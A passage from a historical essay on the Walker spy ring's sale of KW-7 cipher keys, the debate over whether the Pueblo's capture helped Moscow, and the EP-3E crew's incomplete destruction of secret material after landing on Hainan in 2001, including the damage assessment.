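The interrogators also had a list of cipher machines that the ship had not carried, including the KW-26 teletype machine and the KY-8 voice machine. They got little beyond rough sketches, and apparently stopped pressing a man about a machine once they were convinced he did not know it. NSA thought these unusually competent teams might have represented the Soviet Union, but might equally have been working for North Korea alone.

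### The Walker ring

Walker, a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia, was short of money. In October 1967 he photocopied a document at work and put the copy in his pocket, according to USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring U.S. Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and asked to see its security personnel.

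Accounts disagree about the date of the visit. Boris Solomatin, a KGB general who played a key role in handling Walker, also put it in October 1967. In Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, he said he could never forget the date because of what followed. His interviewer, the writer Pete Earley, told him Walker could not remember it and that the FBI had never been certain. Crypto Museum gives December 1967, and Rijmenants (2014), in *Cold War Spy John Walker Dies in Prison*, gives 1968. Walker's former wife told the FBI in November 1984 that he had been spying for over 19 years, which would mean he started in 1965 or earlier.

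Station HYPO reports that in early January 1968 Walker left a package of KW-7 keys in the Virginia countryside at a dead drop, a hiding place for handing over material without meeting. If this is right, the Soviet Union had keys for the KW-7 before North Korea captured the Pueblo's machines.

Walker sold key lists and other secret material for the KW-7, the KL-47 and other systems, including the fleet broadcast, which carried all the US Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote a thesis on how he compromised the broadcast. Whitecaps' *Masters Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005) describes it as a master's thesis written for the Army's Command and General Staff College in June 2005, although other websites date it to 2001.

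At first the KGB pressed Walker to deliver keys regularly, probably every two or three months, according to Crypto Museum. It paid him several thousand dollars a month. From 1970 his handlers wanted him to deliver keys less often.

Walker lost his access when he left the Navy in 1976. (Crypto Museum gives both 1976 and 1983 for his retirement, but 1976 fits better with his later work as a private investigator.) Before leaving, he had recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman who was still serving. He later brought in his brother Arthur, a retired Navy officer, and his son Michael, who stole documents aboard the aircraft carrier Nimitz. He tried to recruit his daughter but failed.

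John Walker's former wife, Barbara, had known about the spying almost from the beginning and had gone along on some of his missions (Batvinis, 2015). She did not know that their son was involved, and later said she would have kept the secret if she had known. She called the FBI's Boston office on 17 November 1984, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). Before making any arrests, FBI officials were describing the case internally as "the biggest cryptographic disaster since WW II."

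The Independent reports that the FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after collecting documents from the Nimitz that he had left at a dead drop. Whitworth received 365 years in prison, Arthur three life terms and Michael 25 years. Walker agreed to help investigators in return for leniency for his son, and received a single life term.

### Did the Soviet Union combine the machine with the keys?

In a popular version of the story, the Pueblo gave Moscow the machine, Walker gave it the keys, and the two together opened American military traffic for seventeen years. But Moscow had more than one way of getting most of what it needed:

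| Possible source | KW-7 hardware | Documents and explanations | KW-7 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pueblo, 1968 | Probably enough parts for one working machine | Repair manuals, technicians' answers | November 1967 to January 1968, except any that the crew burned |
| Losses in Southeast Asia, by early 1969 | Four machines presumed compromised | Not known | Not known |
| The Walker ring, 1967–1985 | None | Service manuals and technical drawings | Repeated deliveries over many years |

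Of these sources, only the ring could supply keys that came into use after January 1968. Even with the ship's hardware, the Soviet Union therefore needed keys from the ring or another source to read later KW-7 messages, unless it could break the cipher without them.

The sale of keys is well documented. Walker cooperated with the authorities after his arrest, and courts sentenced all four men. It is much less certain how much the Soviet Union read with the keys. Solomatin claimed, "We knew everything!" According to Crime Library, he also said that reading American cables helped Moscow tell when the United States was willing to fight and when it was bluffing. But he mentioned in the same interview that another directorate was responsible for ciphers and cipher machines, so he had not supervised the work he was describing. He also had a reason to stress the value of an agent he had helped to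 handle. Crypto Museum puts the number of decrypted messages at well over a million but does not explain where the figure comes from.

#### Whether the Pueblo's machine reached Moscow

The evidence that Moscow received equipment from the Pueblo is circumstantial, chiefly the North Korean cargo flight and the remarks of unnamed NSA sources. Proc gives the weight of a KW-7 as 77 pounds, so the flight's cargo of almost 800 pounds could have included both machines. According to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told a closed hearing in September 1968 that the North Koreans had probably finished exploiting the ship's equipment. General Carter told Congress in March 1969 that it was reasonable to assume that the Soviets had received some of the captured documents and material. Neither man reported seeing proof of a transfer.

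Earley asked Solomatin whether North Korea had handed over a KW-7. Solomatin avoided the question and called the answer unimportant, because Walker and Whitworth had supplied the technical drawings for building one. He cited Walker's admission to the FBI and Earley's own book about Walker, so his statement is not independent evidence for the drawings, though Walker's admission is.

Savard worked out most of the key generator from the written description in one volume of the repair manual, which gives some support to Solomatin's point. Soviet engineers with the same volume, from either Walker or the Pueblo, could presumably have done the same and then built an equivalent circuit. A real machine would still have helped them, since they could have compared its output with their copy's.

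Later changes to the KW-7 also limited what a machine captured in 1968 could do. According to Crypto Museum, the United States probably modified the KW-7 after the Pueblo incident. Between 1977 and 1979 a version appeared that read the daily key from a punched card, and Proc reports that it could not communicate with plugboard machines. A KW-7 from the Pueblo would therefore have needed alterations to be of use against the card version. Crypto Museum suggests that Walker would have received the instructions for any modifications and passed them on. If the Soviet Union did read KW-7 traffic into the 1980s, documents from Walker's ring were probably more useful by then than the Pueblo's machine.

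Crypto Museum also reports two objections, citing a 2001 paper by Bucher, the Pueblo's captain, for at least one of them. One is that the Soviet Union almost certainly already had intact KW-7s lost in Vietnam. Bucher had an interest in showing that his ship's loss was not decisive, but NSA's count of eight missing machines makes the objection plausible.

The other objection is that Walker supplied only keys that were at least two months old and due for destruction. This would undermine the claim that the Soviets used his keys to get advance warning of American B-52 raids in Vietnam, because they could have read the messages only after the raids. But they could still have read messages they had recorded while the keys were in use, and some of the information in them, such as how the US Navy operates, may stay useful for years.

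#### Whether Moscow asked for the seizure

According to Crypto Museum's page on the KW-7, Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said that the Soviets wanted the machine described in Walker's documents and asked North Korea to capture the Pueblo. The same website's page on the ship presents this only as a possible reason for the incident. In March 1999 a television documentary presented it as a conclusion, based on an interview with Kalugin. According to the Pueblo crew's website, quoted in Christensen's *Review of Act of War*, this astonished the crew, some of whom had given interviews for the programme.

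Long before they knew about Walker, some American officials guessed that the Soviets were involved in the seizure. At the first high-level meeting after it, Helms and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, believed that the Russians had at least known about it in advance. President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow suggested that the Russians wanted the ship's advanced electronics.

Moscow would have had little time to ask North Korea to seize the Pueblo in particular. NSA's official history records that the Navy proposed the patrol to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in early December 1967. The ship left Sasebo on the morning of 11 January, local time, and then kept radio silence until the day before its capture. Moscow could more plausibly have asked for any American ship of this type. But if Walker first came to the embassy in December, the KGB had only a few weeks to study his papers, decide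 that it needed a machine and persuade North Korea to act.

The Soviet Union used fishing trawlers to spy off the American coast, and Christensen describes a "gentleman's agreement" with the United States not to attack each other's spy ships. Encouraging an ally to seize an American one would also have put that agreement at risk to obtain a KW-7, a machine that American forces were already losing in Vietnam.

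Heath disagreed. According to Crypto Museum, she concluded from publicly available evidence that the seizure was more than likely connected with Walker's activities. She also concluded that the Soviets could break the KW-7's cipher. One argument for this is that Walker's handlers began to want fewer deliveries in 1970. They may by then have been able to read some traffic without keys, or they may have found another source of keys. A simpler explanation is that every delivery gave the FBI a chance to catch him. Fewer deliveries also do not imply fewer keys, since he could have handed over several months' worth at a time.

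The Soviet Union very likely read a large amount of KW-7 traffic with Walker's keys, and quite likely examined material from the Pueblo. The claim that it needed the Pueblo's machine to read the traffic is a weak inference, given the alternatives. The story that the Soviet Union ordered the capture rests mainly on Kalugin's word.

### Why the Navy did not replace the stolen keys

The day after the Pueblo's capture, users of its current KW-7 keys received orders to stop using them. Nobody gave such an order for the keys Walker sold, because nobody knew he had copied them. When an enemy captures a ship, its owner knows roughly which keys are gone. When someone photographs a key list, the original stays in the safe, so nothing is missing at inventory, and the custodian can later destroy the list on schedule and sign for it.

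Heath argued that the Navy's system had made such copying practically impossible to detect or prevent. In her abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), she blamed cursory background investigations and the large number of people with access to the keys. She also thought the Navy's audits could not have revealed illicit copying even in theory. Many organizations shared responsibility for the system's security, which left gaps between them. The KW-7 had the same weakness. A key list with 600 copies has to be kept safe everywhere it is held, because a spy needs access to only one copy.

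The United States might still have discovered the leak from how its enemies used the information. NSA looked for such evidence in 1969 when it considered the tactical codes lost with the Pueblo. It reasoned that if an enemy were exploiting them heavily in Vietnam, signs that the enemy knew of American combat missions in advance would soon appear, and it found none. But this test can fail when an enemy acts sparingly on what it reads, or when the country whose codes are being read blames its setbacks on something else. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers* argues that twenty years of military failures should have alerted the United States to the Walker ring.

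Institutions may also be reluctant to suspect their own ciphers. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the Walker case with that of the German navy in the Second World War, whose messages the British were reading. When Admiral Dönitz suspected a leak, the service responsible for the navy's ciphers carried out the investigation, and this probably biased it against finding a fault. NSA was in a similar position in 1969, because it had designed the KW-7, supplied the keys and assessed the damage. Its cipher was sounder than the Germans', but that did not help it judge whether Navy personnel were selling the keys.

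Even a well-executed emergency destruction could not make up for Walker's sale of keys. When a crowd stormed the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the communications staff removed and destroyed the secret boards and card readers of a KW-7. Crypto Museum concludes that no critical components fell into enemy hands, but by 1979 the Soviet Union had been buying KW-7 keys for more than a decade.

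Keeping the keys separate from the machine protected American messages from an enemy that had only the machine, as North Korea probably did after the keys changed, but not from one that was also buying the keys from someone inside the Navy. NSA had correctly stated this limit in 1969, but it made the mistake of treating the theft of keys as unlikely without examining how well the Navy guarded them. An AI model stored in encrypted form on a vehicle would have the same weakness, since a captor who had bought the key elsewhere could decrypt the model even if the vehicle's own copy of the key had been erased in time.

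## The EP-3E over Hainan, April 2001: what the crew did in 55 minutes

The EP-3E's crew had 55 minutes between the collision and leaving the aircraft, about as long as the Pueblo's crew had between the order to destroy and the boarding. The EP-3E's crew could erase the keys in its cipher machines on command, but still had to get rid of paper, tapes and laptops by hand.

Two official investigations cover those minutes. The fuller is the joint assessment that the U.S. Navy and NSA finished in July 2001. Its team interviewed all 24 crew members a second time, re-enacted parts of the destruction and examined the aircraft after China returned it. The team promised to use the answers only to assess the damage, which gave the crew less reason to hide mistakes. The Intercept published the full text in 2017 with its article *Burn After Reading*, which drew on the files of Edward Snowden, a former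 NSA contractor, and on interviews with the pilot and another crew member.

The Navy apparently conducted the other investigation alone. It released a censored copy of the report in 2003, after Jane's Defense Weekly requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, the investigators found no fault with the crew's performance and did not assess the damage.

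### From the collision to the runway

Lieutenant Shane Osborn commanded the aircraft and the mission. The EP-3E was flying straight and level on autopilot when a Chinese fighter approached from behind on the left for the third time in about three minutes. The fighter had come within ten feet on the first pass and within five on the second. On the third it closed too fast, and the EP-3E's outer left propeller cut the fighter in half just ahead of the tail fin. Washington and Beijing disagreed over the cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

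Debris from the fighter destroyed the EP-3E's nose cone and damaged two propellers and an engine. The plane rolled almost upside down and fell more than 8,000 feet before Osborn regained partial control, then another 6,000 before he could hold his altitude. The joint assessment gives these times:

| GMT | Minutes after the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:05 | 0 | Collision at 22,500 feet. During the dive Osborn orders the crew to prepare to bail out |
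| Probably before 01:13 | Several | With partial control regained, he orders them to prepare to ditch and to begin emergency destruction |
| 01:13 | 8 | The crew sends a distress call by secure satellite radio |
| 01:34 | 29 | Osborn lands at Lingshui, a Chinese military airfield on Hainan |
| 01:41 | 36 | The crew reports by satellite radio that it is on the ground |
| About 02:00 | 55 | Osborn orders the crew off the plane |

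Once Osborn could keep the plane at 8,000 feet, he considered bailing out, ditching (deliberately landing on water) and landing at an airfield. He was unsure the crew would survive a jump and thought the damaged plane was unlikely to survive a ditching. He later told The Intercept that he had no flaps to slow the plane, instruments had failed, and the plane was 30,000 pounds too heavy for a normal landing. The navigator gave him a course to Lingshui, the closest airfield.

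The crew therefore had 29 minutes in the air and about 26 on the ground. The Intercept gives about 40 minutes in the air, which does not fit the assessors' times. The crew could not spend all of the time in the air on destruction, because they spent the first minutes preparing to jump and the last ones strapped into their seats. The Navy's investigators put the rate of descent at 4,000 feet a minute, so the whole fall would have taken three or four minutes. If the order to destroy came at about 01:10 and the crew strapped in five minutes before landing, they had 19 minutes. A crew member told The Intercept that they had about 20, and *Benefits to China Downplayed* (Worthington, 2001) gives 12 to 20, based on early reports.

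### Why most of the crew expected to ditch

EP-3E crews normally talk over an intercom through headsets, and cabin loudspeakers carry general announcements. Osborn used the loudspeakers to order the crew to prepare to bail out. Everyone in the cabin then took off their headsets to put on parachutes, survival vests and helmets.

The helmets fitted tightly and shut out sound. The damaged plane was so noisy that people wearing them could barely hear the loudspeakers, or each other when they shouted at close range. A helmet could be plugged into the intercom with the same cable as a headset, but the cable would have stopped the crew from moving around. During the destruction, nobody behind the navigator's station had a helmet plugged in.

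In an emergency, the senior evaluator, an officer in the cabin, passes information between the pilots and the rest of the crew. On this flight, he plugged in his helmet to report that everyone was ready to jump, but his microphone failed, so he had to send a runner to the cockpit.

Osborn also used the loudspeakers to order the crew to prepare to ditch and start destroying secret material. Many did not hear the order and joined in because they saw others at work. When he decided to land instead, he made no announcement. The people in the cockpit discussed the landing over the intercom, which the crew in the cabin could not hear. Osborn told the senior evaluator face to face, who did not pass the news on.

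Some of the crew plugged their helmets into the intercom after strapping in for the ditching. Others had trouble with tangled cords or did not know how to connect them, and those whose ditching stations were in the galley had no intercom. Many discovered that they were landing only when they saw land through a window or heard the landing gear come down. Even Jeff Vignery, the third pilot, who was in the cockpit when the fighter hit, recalled in The Aviationist's *The Hainan Island Incident* (2026) that he left for his ditching station assuming the plane would come down in the sea.

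This misunderstanding determined what happened to some of the most secret material aboard. The EP-3E carried one group of operators who intercepted radar signals and another who intercepted communications. The officer in charge of the communications group, the communications evaluator, expected the plane to sink. Squadron rules allowed secrets to go down with an aircraft that ditched in deep water, so the officer decided not to throw out the group's material. That would have been sensible if the plane had ditched in deep water, but the assessors criticized the officer for not finding out what Osborn intended.

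The assessors placed the start of the destruction at the order to ditch, before Osborn decided to land, and they are probably right. The crew member interviewed by The Intercept remembered it starting with the decision to land, and the summary in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* gives the same account. But most of the people destroying the equipment did not know about that decision, so it can hardly have prompted them to start. According to CBS News, the Navy's investigators also found that the crew began before the rules required it.

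### How the crew lost its radio link

Just after the collision, the operator of a secure satellite data link repeatedly tried to send the words "GOING DOWN." Nobody received them, and the attempts ended when the crew destroyed the equipment. The navigator made distress calls over a separate satellite radio for secure voice messages, and at least one of her calls reached intelligence centres in the United States.

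During the destruction, however, someone cut the power to the voice radio, which erased every frequency stored in its memory. The crew also destroyed the written list of frequencies and the radio's keying material. They could no longer reach their own side, and still could not when Osborn landed in China.

The crew could restore the link only because they had not destroyed the radio's secrets as thoroughly as they intended. Nobody had zeroized the encryption device attached to the radio, so it presumably still held a usable key. On the ground, the senior evaluator remembered the right frequency and retuned the radio. The crew reported their landing over the link and zeroized the device after their last message.

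The crew got little guidance from headquarters. Osborn did not ask for instructions, and he ended the connection before senior commanders in the Pacific could come to the radio. The assessors noted that no written policy covered what an EP-3E crew should do after a forced landing in China, including whether to destroy the aircraft itself.

The pilots also failed to reach the Chinese. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Crew Relives Its 11 Anxious Days*, they sent more than a dozen distress calls, which China says it never received. Patrick Honeck, one of the pilots, suspected the Chinese had heard the calls, because so many people were waiting at the airfield.

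The joint assessment makes the Chinese denial more plausible. The pilots called on an emergency frequency in the band that American and allied military aircraft use, while Chinese military aircraft used a different band. Lingshui's frequency was not in the pilots' handbooks. Some of the communications operators on board knew it, and about twenty minutes before the collision they had heard the fighters using it as they prepared to take off, but nobody in the cockpit asked them. Osborn had also flown a pass over the airfield before landing, which is another possible explanation for the large reception party.

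### Three groups and one hatchet

Nobody in the cabin could hear what everyone was doing, so the crew split into three independent groups: those in and around the cockpit, the radar operators, and the communications operators.

The pilots, flight engineers and navigator were fully occupied keeping the plane in the air. Crew members hurriedly grabbed papers in the cockpit, secret or not, and passed them back for destruction. The papers destroyed included the pilots' emergency checklists, even though the pilots were still flying a badly damaged aircraft. Off-duty members of the flight crew went to the galley to prepare for ditching and took almost no part in the destruction.

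The navigator collected most of the keying material in an aluminium box. Someone then took the box from her and used it as a hammer. A crew member told The Intercept that he had been handed a "super heavy" briefcase and told to smash everything in sight with it. The Intercept says this was probably the key box, so he may not have known what was in it. The box burst open and scattered keying material around the cabin. The crew lost time gathering and repacking the material before they threw it out of the plane. The assessors estimated that 95 percent of the keys and codebooks aboard went into the sea.

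The radar operators packed documents into satchels, zeroized their installed equipment and then started hitting it. The plane carried no shredder and no tools for destroying equipment. Its fire axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches (40 centimetres) long, intended for cutting through the plane's internal walls in an evacuation. Most of the blows landed on screens and controls, which were fragile and easy to reach. The tuners and signal processors, which performed the system's main functions, survived because they were ruggedly built and harder to reach. The Pueblo's crew had made much the same mistake when they beat in the front panels of their receivers.

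The senior evaluator used the hatchet on the laptops himself, then threw material out of the hatch over the right wing while three others held on to him so that the airflow would not suck him out. He threw out two of the radar group's laptops, some of its documents and a number of data tapes, along with ordinary binders and keyboards. Nobody could keep a list. While doing this work, he could not keep track of what the rest of the cabin was doing, although he was the person best placed to do so and the only one in the cabin known to have heard that the plane was going to land.

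The communications operators gathered their documents and passed them forward towards the open hatch. At their supervisor's station, they packed material into locking leather satchels to throw out, but then put it in a nearby cabinet because they expected to ditch the aircraft. Several people thought the material should still go out of the hatch, but none of them raised this with the communications evaluator.

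The crew had brought six portable computers aboard, and only two of them left the plane before it landed:

| Computer | What the crew did to it | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|
| First radar laptop | Struck it with the axe, probably ruining the disk | In the sea |
| Second radar laptop | Struck it with the axe, but the disk probably survived | In the sea |
| Third radar laptop | Struck it with the axe, but the disk probably survived | On the plane |
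| Communications supervisor's laptop | Struck it with the axe and damaged it severely | On the plane |
| Portable computer for processing signals | Threw it to the floor and kicked it | On the plane |
| Laptop with signals analysis software | Stowed it undamaged in the galley | On the plane |

The axe probably ruined only one of the radar group's three disks. That disk also went into the sea, so the damage added little protection unless divers could have found it. The assessors considered the last two computers in the table the most sensitive systems on the aircraft. The portable computer's hard disk was locked in place, so the crew tried to destroy it by breaking the whole machine.

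### Twenty-six minutes on the ground

After landing, the plane followed a truck to a spot off the runway and kept its engines running for about ten minutes. Between 20 and 24 Chinese military personnel gathered around it. Six to eight of them had bolt-action rifles, which they did not point at the crew. Anything the crew threw out of the hatch now would have ended up with the Chinese military.

The crew could still have used the axe, but instead they tore up papers and tapes and scattered the pieces around the cabin. According to CBS News, Navy investigators found that the crew had also hidden some secret material on the plane. The communications evaluator did not tell Osborn or the senior evaluator that all the group's papers and computers were still aboard. Several others knew that a lot of secret material remained and did not mention it either.

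Osborn and the senior evaluator assumed the destruction was complete, and neither asked the crew or ordered a search. When Osborn left the plane, he believed only scraps of paper and broken equipment remained. The state of the cabin may have misled him. The crew member who spoke to The Intercept described ripped-out wires and smashed screens, and said the crew had wrecked the inside of the plane as much as they could. A search would probably have turned up the undamaged laptop and the cabinet full of documents. With 26 minutes and a hatchet, the crew might then have seriously damaged the laptop's disks, if they knew where in the case to strike.

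### One drill among 24 people

Four days after the landing, Worthington reported in the Chicago Tribune that such crews were routinely trained to destroy the secret material they worked with. The assessors found that this crew had hardly trained for it at all:

| Training in emergency destruction | Crew members |
|---|---|
| Had taken part in a drill in flight | 1 |
| Had learned the procedures without any drill or walk-through | 15 |
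| None | 8 |

Nobody had practised emergency destruction together with another emergency, such as a damaged aircraft. The only evidence of instruction or drills in the training records was signatures on individual qualification forms. The assessors called what training there was "lackadaisical" and its scenarios unrealistic. The crew member recalled endless parachute and fire drills, but told The Intercept that "we never practiced emergency destruction procedures for classified data."

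The squadron's own rules required everyone to receive the training. They also required each crew to practise before deploying and to hold at least one drill during the deployment, but this crew had done neither.

One reason was that the crew came from two organizations. The squadron's members prepared in the United States before deploying, while the communications operators came from a separate Navy command at Misawa, Japan, and trained there. Crews assembled this way often did not meet in full until their first mission. The officers in charge, Osborn and the senior evaluator, were also both on their first deployment in those positions.

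The squadron's emergency plan was on the plane, with a detachable checklist for each crew member who had a task, but the senior evaluator decided there was no time to fetch it. The plan set out who was responsible for what, which might have helped the three groups work together. But it didn't explain how to destroy a computer. The only methods it named were shredding, tearing, throwing overboard and striking with an axe. The NSA had detailed instructions for wiping or destroying computer disks, but they covered routine disposal, not emergencies.

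The assessors called lack of training the primary cause of the losses. The missing announcement about the landing was a more direct cause of the loss of the signals laptop and the packed satchels. The two causes overlap because a crew that had practised in helmets would have been more likely to notice that orders were not getting through.

### The Aberdeen tests

The assessors had the crew's rough treatment of the computers re-enacted at the Aberdeen Test Center, a US Army facility in Maryland, to find out whether it could have destroyed the data. The testers used machines of the same or a similar type and rebuilt the relevant parts of the cabin, including the floor, chairs and tabletops. They measured the force of the impacts, filmed them, and put in a fresh hard disk at each stage so they could tell which blow had done the most damage.

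The testers lifted the portable computer about five feet (1.5 metres) and threw it down, and it landed on the edge nearest the disk. They removed the disk for analysis, put in a new one, and threw the computer down four more times. They planned to repeat the whole sequence. They did not try to imitate the kicks the crew had given the computer between throws.

They ran the signals laptop for five minutes with its lid closed, as it might have been on the plane, then knocked it off a table so that it bounced off a chair seat onto the floor. They changed its two disks and leaned it against a chair rail, and a person weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamped on it with one foot until it broke apart. They slammed the communications supervisor's laptop face down on a table to crack its hinge, changed its disk, dropped the laptop across two chair rails and stamped on it in the same way.

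The assessors could not rule out data recovery from any of the three damaged computers. The tests showed that a person can break a laptop into pieces and still leave its disk readable. NSA got a similar result in 1969 when it re-enacted the destruction aboard the Pueblo with the same types of circuit board.

The result means only that recovery remained possible, not that anyone had recovered the data from every disk. The re-enactment may also have understated the damage, because the assessors wrote elsewhere that the crew struck the supervisor's laptop with an axe, but the test plan included no axe blows. The replacement for this laptop was also a slightly different model, with two extra screws holding the disk in place.

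The assessors wrote that the crew stowed the signals laptop undamaged, and it came back from China with no visible damage to its case. Yet the testers stamped an identical laptop to pieces. The assessors do not discuss this discrepancy. Perhaps the crew's memories conflicted and the testers worked from an early version of their account.

The assessors relied mainly on the computers that China returned and used the tests as supporting evidence. The portable computer's disk came back shattered inside a casing that looked undamaged, and the re-enacted throws had not damaged any disk. The assessors concluded that the crew had not broken the disk and that Chinese technicians probably had, after copying its contents.

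### Was there enough time?

The joint assessors concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and called the crew's overall performance in protecting secrets poor. The Navy's own investigators wrote that the crew had worked "with very little time prior to landing" and while "probably still in shock." They also stated that complete destruction "did not occur," according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003). In March 2003 Admiral William Fallon, the Navy's second-ranking officer, recommended no disciplinary action, on the grounds that the crew had performed well in dire circumstances.

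The joint assessors were probably right about the time for anything that people could carry. The communications operators had already packed their satchels, and their computers were portable. All of it would probably have fitted through a hatch over a wing, which is big enough for a person to climb through, and throwing it out would have taken a few minutes. The crew did throw out keyboards. But nobody could have removed the aircraft's built-in receivers and processors in 20 minutes.

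The aircraft's condition made the crew's work harder. The Aviationist quotes Vignery comparing the shaking to a washing machine spinning with a single wet towel stuck on one side. A radio antenna had wrapped around part of the tail, and anyone working at the open hatch risked falling out. But the radar group used the hatch in these conditions, so the shaking and danger do not explain why the communications group's material stayed aboard.

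The assessors accepted that everyone was in shock to some degree. They argued, however, that the crew had prepared to bail out largely correctly because they had drilled it many times, and that training could have helped them carry out the destruction too. The comparison is useful because it involves the same crew within the same few minutes, but it probably overstates what drills would have achieved. Putting on a parachute is a fixed routine that a person's own life depends on, while destroying secrets requires deciding which papers and machines matter most.

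The two verdicts differ less than they seem to, because the investigators were asking different questions. The joint team wanted to know why the material was lost. Fallon had to decide whether anyone deserved punishment, and the joint team had promised the crew not to use their most candid statements for that purpose. The findings on training are harder to reconcile. The Navy's investigators described the crew as fully qualified and ready for the mission, although eight of its members had no training in emergency destruction. Perhaps they meant that the crew was qualified to fly and collect intelligence. They did recommend requiring crews to practise destruction.

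Other critics objected to the landing itself. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, said in 2014 that Osborn should have ditched the plane or taken it anywhere but China. He later told The Intercept that he was reluctant to second-guess the pilot but still thought Vietnam would have been a better choice. Vietnam was about 180 miles from the collision, or 40 to 45 minutes at the 240 knots the crew reported in its distress call. Hainan was about 70 miles away, or less than 20 minutes, and Osborn did not know how long the plane would hold together. The assessors praised his flying for saving 24 lives.

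They placed much of the responsibility on the commands above the crew. Chinese fighters had been coming closer for months, four times to within 50 feet, and the United States had protested to Beijing in December 2000. But no command in the Pacific or in Washington gave the crews new instructions for such encounters, and the commands that sent this crew out had not checked whether it could carry out emergency destruction.

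## What China obtained from the EP-3E, and why the codes fared better than the software

China released the EP-3E's crew after 11 days but kept the aircraft much longer. According to The Intercept, China agreed to return the plane only in pieces, and technicians from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, were still taking it apart at Lingshui in late June 2001. Chinese engineers therefore had many weeks to study what the crew had left aboard.

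The Chinese examined the plane's equipment while they held it. After the plane came back, U.S. Navy and NSA assessors removed more than 500 pieces of equipment and inspected about 300 for tampering. Someone had remounted one unit upside down and left others without screws or with loose connectors. Some computer boards and chips had signs of reverse engineering that were visible only under a microscope. The team also searched for hidden bugs and found none, though it could not rule out an undetectable one.

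### How the assessors rated the damage

The assessors rated each loss by how hard it would be for US signals intelligence and communications security to recover from it:

| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| Low | Slight harm at most, which ordinary work would make good |
| Medium | Serious harm, which a concentrated effort could repair |
| High | Very serious harm, which no effort could repair |

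They gave nothing a high rating, but the scale measures trouble for the United States, not benefit to China. An American program that taught Chinese engineers a great deal would still get a low rating if the United States could carry on much as before.

The assessors also assumed the worst case, in which China fully exploited everything it had captured and used it to maximum advantage. Their ratings therefore describe the damage the known losses could cause, not damage anyone had observed. The ratings may still be too low, because they leave out the extra damage if China shared the material with other countries and cover only what the assessors knew was aboard. The crew had left an incomplete inventory in Okinawa, and some secret items were discovered only when the aircraft returned.

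| Material | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher machines, keys and codebooks | Low | Keys replaced, machines zeroized |
| Portable signal processor | Medium | Everything on it exposed |
| Laptop with signals analysis software | Medium | Everything on it exposed, including source code |
| Documents on intercepting communications | Medium | Showed which Chinese signals the United States collected |
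| Radar data | Medium | Showed what the United States knew and did not know |
| Communications supervisor's laptop | Low | Badly damaged by the crew |
| Built-in communications receivers | Low | Antiquated technology |
| Tactical signals intelligence against China as a whole | Medium | Several medium losses |
| All signals intelligence against China | Low | No exposure of satellites or clandestine collection |

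The last two rows are compatible because aircraft, ships and other mobile units do only part of the collecting, and the plane carried nothing that exposed how the rest is done.

### The keys and cipher machines

Within hours of the landing, NSA staff contacted Okinawa to find out which keys and cipher machines were on the plane. The same day, 1 April, they told the authorities in charge of each affected key to replace it. They made sure new keys were already in the Pacific or could be produced and delivered quickly by NSA, and they sent some by encrypted radio link. In less than 15 hours, every exposed key except one was out of service.

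The worldwide key for authenticating GPS signals was the exception. Replacing it took 11 days because all 250,000 users, some of them in partner countries, needed the new key before the old one could go out of service.

Someone who captures an authentication key can forge signals that the users' receivers will accept, but only until the users change the key. A captured encryption key remains useful after such a change because it can still decrypt recorded messages that were encrypted with it.

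The estimated 5 percent of keying material that the crew did not throw out of the aircraft included 16 keys and codebooks, nearly all for 31 March and 1 April. The crew had torn them up by hand, and American experts showed they could piece together key tape torn the same way. The team found several fragments of key in the returned aircraft, but China had kept others.

If China reassembled a tape, it could read any traffic it had recorded on those networks during the two days, because it had the right cipher machines. NSA asked the network authorities what they had sent. They had sent little because it was a weekend, and the vulnerable messages were low-level tactical reports that soon lost their value. This was partly luck, since the same scraps of tape could have exposed more on a busy weekday.

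The 16 cipher machines that stayed on the plane no longer held keys, and examples of each type had already fallen into foreign hands, though not directly into China's. Parts of one type had appeared on internet auction sites. China had been trying hard to get such machines, so it probably still welcomed them. *The equipment aboard an EP-3E electronic surveillance plane* (2017), an analysis of the leaked assessment, notes that the assessors did not make clear whether China removed the machines before returning the aircraft. But they did write that Chinese personnel had at least examined the machines, which suggests that some came back.

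The assessors' greatest concern about the cipher equipment was that China might copy American design methods. The machines and key tapes showed how the United States generates good random numbers and designs equipment to fail safely. If Chinese designers adopted these methods, NSA would find Chinese messages harder to read. Tordella had the same worry about the Pueblo's machines in 1969.

### The signal processor and the analysis laptop

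The two most sensitive systems aboard were portable computers. One ran a signal processor called LUNCHBOX, which handled the digital messages passed between radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and their control centres. Reading these messages reveals, almost at once, what a country's air defences see. LUNCHBOX could process 40 such signals from around the world and held detailed working notes for 29 of them. China was known to use only two of the 40.

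Most of what the processor could reveal therefore concerned other countries. The assessors worried that China might pass the information to states such as Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Russia and Vietnam. Those states could then move their messages to landlines or to radios that keep changing frequency, and American forces would lose warning of what the states' air defences were doing. The assessors thought encryption was less likely, because these messages have to arrive quickly and soon go out of date.

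The other computer was a laptop with MARTES, a set of tools for collecting, analyzing and processing signals. It contained much more than an operator needed to run the tools:

| On the laptop | What it offered a captor |
|---|---|
| Executable programs | The tools themselves, ready to run |
| Source code | The instructions as programmers wrote them, which others can study and change |
| Help files and tutorials | Training without an American instructor |
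| Signal parameter files | Descriptions of particular signals, some of them Chinese |
| Sample signals, some simulated and some real intercepts | Material for checking that the tools work |
| A manual on classifying radio signals | Together with the files, an overview of how the United States exploits foreign signals |

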